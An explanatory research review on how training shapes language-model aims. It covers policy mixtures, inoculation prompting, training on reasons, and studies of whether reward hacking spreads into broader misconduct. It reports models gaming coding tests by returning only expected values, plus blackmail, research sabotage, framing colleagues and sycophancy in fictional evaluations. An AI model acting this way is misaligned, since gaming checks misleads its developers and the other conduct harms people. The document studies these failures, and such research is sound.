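When a language model is rewarded for repairing programs, it can be hard to tell what it has learned, just as it can be hard to tell whether a mouse has learned to find cheese or to go to the corner if the cheese was always there. Suppose a program overcharges for heavy parcels, and a developer rewards the model if the repaired program passes three tests. A correct repair earns the reward whether the model aims to fix the fault, pass the tests or please the grader, and these aims call for different behaviour only in other situations.

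| Later situation | Fix the fault | Pass the tests | Please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover only three parcels | Correct the price of every parcel | Get those three prices right by any method | The same, if the tests are the only grader |
| One test expects a wrong price | Point out the bad test | Produce the wrong price | Depends on whether the grader knows about the mistake |
| There are no tests, and a customer reads a summary | Correct the prices | No guidance | Write a summary the customer will like |

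Training adjusts the network to make rewarded answers more likely, which also changes the model's answers to other requests. If the adjustments mostly strengthen careful debugging, the model should also do well when the tests are poor. If they mostly strengthen matching the expected output, it may write a program that works only for the three parcels in the tests. Saying that training strengthened an aim is shorthand for such a pattern across situations.

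### A model built from known policies

In an ordinary model, nobody can see which patterns are competing. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, therefore built models from policies they had written themselves. In the ideal case, the model's answer y to a request x has the probability

π_w(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

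where the weight wᵢ is the chance that the model answers according to policy i.

The simplest version has two policies, named Alice and Bob. Every request is a multiple-choice question with the label A or B in front. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 example answers. Half came from each policy, and every answer started with the policy's name. Afterwards, the model answered as each policy about half the time.

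They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The original Gemma model scored 65%, so the training mostly changed when the model used its knowledge.

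To explain the selection, Barzdukas and colleagues analysed an ideal mixture in which only the weights can change. Each policy has a score ηᵢ, and wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Training changes the score at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. They proved that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead, because the rate is proportional to wᵢ.

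Another of their experiments contains such a tie. Each question was labelled with a year from 2024 to 2027, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. These policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the example answers. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to 2025 questions, which the second and third policies both answered, so both earned the same reward.

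If those proportions are the starting weights and every answer is correct, R̄ is 0.20. The second policy's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the third's at 0.04. When the first policy's weight has fallen to 10%, the equations predict weights of 83% for the second and 7% for the third. In the experiment, the trained model followed the second policy 81% of the time. An aim that is already common in a model can therefore become dominant without earning more reward than its rival, much as early goals persisted in the agents that sought coloured shapes.

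Further training on 2026 questions, which only the third policy answers, raised that policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero, but none of the three policies answered those questions, so training had no better policy to select.

The largest version has six labels and 20 policies, each of which answers questions under three labels and refuses the rest. Training on label A alone would leave ten policies tied for the highest reward, and training on A and D would leave four. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on A, D and F, and only one policy answers questions under all three. That policy took over, and accuracy reached about 60% on the three trained labels and zero on the others.

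The two-policy result also held in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. It was slightly weaker when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. The experiments show that successful training can make behaviour worse elsewhere. But because the researchers put the refusals into the model, the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces such competing policies.

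### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A developer who suspects that training answers fit an unwanted aim can change the instruction that precedes them to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction before using the model. For example, if the instruction asks for a program that passes only the visible tests, such a program is an example of following instructions and no longer evidence that the model should cheat in general. Two teams proposed this method in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting.

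In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the technique on a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on correct maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

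The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has less to change. Fine-tuning raises the probability p of each word in the example answer by pushing up that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish opening word has a probability of 1% after the maths problem alone and 95% after the instruction. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so training with the instruction does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are still unlikely with the instruction, so the model learns to use them.

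To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model to associate one invented character with Spanish and another with writing in capital letters. Naming the Spanish-speaking character in the training prompts then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but naming the other character worked less well than asking for capital letters.

The experiment closest to the parcel program is in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen 2 7B on Python problems that each showed one test. Every example answer just returned the value that test expected, and two hidden tests checked whether a solution worked more generally.

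After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often wrote programs that passed only the visible test. It did this less, and solved more problems correctly, when the training prompts had asked for code that works only on that test. With two of the four wordings of this request, the model did better than before training, although all its training examples were bad solutions. Wichers and colleagues think the bad solutions still taught it to write valid Python and follow the format. When half of the examples were correct solutions, the model did better than before training with all four wordings.

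In another test of the method, a model was trained on replies to people who had proposed a solution to a maths problem. The proposed solution was always right in training, so "check the solution" and "agree with the person" led to the same reply. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong solutions. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so the method can be sensitive to small differences in wording.

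Both teams checked whether any change of prompt would have worked. In the Python experiment, four unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, were much less effective than instructions that asked for the bad solutions. Tan and colleagues used code with hidden security flaws. Fine-tuning on such code can also make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors prevented most of this effect, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

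*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. A model may learn to show a behaviour only when that prompt is present. The two control experiments suggest that this does not fully explain the effect.

Surprise may not be the full explanation either. In four comparisons, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the instructions in the main Python experiment worked even though none of them made the untrained Qwen model produce a solution that passed only the visible test. They may have raised the probability of such solutions by too little to show up in a sample of answers.

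The method also requires the developer to know what to ask for. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could still bring out the misconduct. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, even sentences that resemble the training instruction but mean the opposite can do so. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore adds good answers under other prompts, including some that ask for the opposite behaviour.

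### Teaching reasons

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged, but in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the reasons given in them. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, and three fictional tests in which it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, it did so in 22% of attempts.

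The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well, but such behaviour can fit more than one aim. An assistant that ignores a chance to blackmail somebody might be respecting that person's privacy, following the rules of one particular story or getting on with its task.

To get answers that included reasons, Kutasov and colleagues generated new ones with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to avoid deception. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example but discussed its values more often. The researchers also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

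| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with more discussion of values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

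The results were similar when every dataset contained exactly 8,000 conversations, so the amount of data does not explain the benefit of adding reasons.

The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broad automated assessment that none of the training sets imitated. Training on dilemmas like those in the original tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misconduct in this assessment, so a developer who looked only at the original tests would have overestimated how much that training had helped.

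Most of the benefit of the advice came from the last step in writing it, when Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, close to the original. The revision could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The comparison between 15% and 3% isolates it better because the assistant behaved well in both sets, but the added instruction may have changed the answers in other ways.

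Kutasov and colleagues also tried instructing the model to stop at nothing. Placing this instruction before well-behaved answers during training reduced later misconduct more than training without it. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The account based on surprise predicts the result, because good behaviour is unexpected after such an instruction and so training on it changes the model more.

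In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless answers. However, Korbak and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the benefits of similar documents often disappeared after further training. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit tests if training rewards it.

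### Does exploiting tests lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to exploit tests may learn only that, or it may start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied this with Anthropic's models and coding tasks. The models first learned about loopholes in the tests from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using the loopholes. These models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals.

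In a 2026 study, two openly available models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, learned to exploit many kinds of coding test and sometimes did so on unfamiliar tasks. Yet both models' scores on the six misconduct tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study stayed near zero, a very different result from that study's. The only exception was a test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before the training too.

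Two other teams tried to reproduce the original finding with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), carried out at the UK AI Security Institute, followed the original procedure closely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used a simpler set of tasks with deliberately incorrect tests.

| Models | Source of the loopholes | Training tasks | Wider misconduct |
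|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Hints or documents | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Strong |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Contest problems with three loopholes | Inconsistent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hints | 103 problems with wrong tests | Clear increase |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Discovered during training | Many coding tasks and loopholes | Almost none |

The choice of model seems to explain part of the difference. Two of the studies tested GPT-OSS 120b, and both found little wider misconduct in it. Golechha and colleagues saw a minimal increase with hints alone, and a fall in its misconduct score with hints and documents together. Their most affected models were from the Olmo family. In one run after training on documents, the smaller Olmo model's average score reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a human colleague in 65% of attempts at one test.

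But GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 can develop broad misconduct. Both did after fine-tuning on bad examples, so the cause must also lie partly in how reinforcement learning affects them.

How a model learns about the loopholes may also matter. A document or hint presents the loopholes as forms of cheating, which the model may already associate with other bad behaviour. A model that discovers them by trial and error may learn them only as useful techniques. The documents cannot be essential, because the Llama models became more misaligned with hints alone. Their misconduct rose as they began to exploit the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to.

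Golechha and colleagues' prompts described the loopholes and also asked the model not to use them, so a model that exploited them was rewarded for disobedience as well. The team that trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b had seen no wider misconduct, and tested whether disobedience was needed to produce it by adding strong warnings against exploiting the tests. Wider misconduct still did not appear. But the team added the warnings only after the models had learned to exploit the tests, and the models never mentioned the warnings in their written reasoning. Warnings from the start might have had a different effect.

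The number of loopholes is another possible cause. A model that uses the same two or three loopholes on every task might develop a general habit of cheating, while one that needs many different loopholes might learn each separately. This fits the table, but the Kimi study says its tasks were probably not more varied than Anthropic's. Its reinforcement learning may also have been too weak, especially for Kimi K2.5, which was harder to train.

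These explanations overlap because the studies differ in several ways at once. A better test would train one model on the same tasks, with hints in some runs and not in others. The model would have to be able to find the loopholes without hints. It would also have to be able to develop wider misconduct, as Llama 3.3 70B can.

Inoculation prompting worked in some of these studies. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a prompt describing exploitation as acceptable prevented wider misconduct most reliably. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with the Llama models, which still exploited the tests but scored about the same on misconduct as models that never exploited them. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, perhaps because they had less misconduct to prevent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites another study in which the method gave only partial protection against exploitation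 itself.

### When "aim" is only shorthand

A model's statements may not reveal its aim. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting tests as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then defended this view in conversation, even when challenged, and judged its own exploits more favourably. But after reinforcement learning taught it to exploit tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

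A different set of documents, which associated exploiting tests with judging actions by their consequences, did change how the model generalised. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave reasons based on consequences more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one, such as the association between cheating and malice. Each model expressed the view in its own documents, so one could not tell from their statements which training would have the intended effect.

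A single network can also seem to have different aims under different names. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the story gave the AI system another name. So "Claude wants to avoid harm" may describe only how the network behaves when it plays the character called Claude.

Saying that a model wants high scores is most useful when it predicts what the model will do in a new situation. If Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b had come to want high scores, they should have looked for loopholes wherever they could see how the score worked. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which learned exploits carried over to new tasks and to other models. But in the Kimi study, exploits carried over unevenly. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they thought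 of and then stopped, even when a little more searching would have revealed a better one. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of exploits for coding tasks and only slightly preferred them to honest attempts.

Models also differ in how far learned exploits carry over to new tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments in which Qwen models trained on some exploits used new ones more often only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. Yet GPT-OSS 120b showed little of the wider misconduct seen in Claude. Both models learned to cheat, so that fact alone does not predict how either will treat a colleague.
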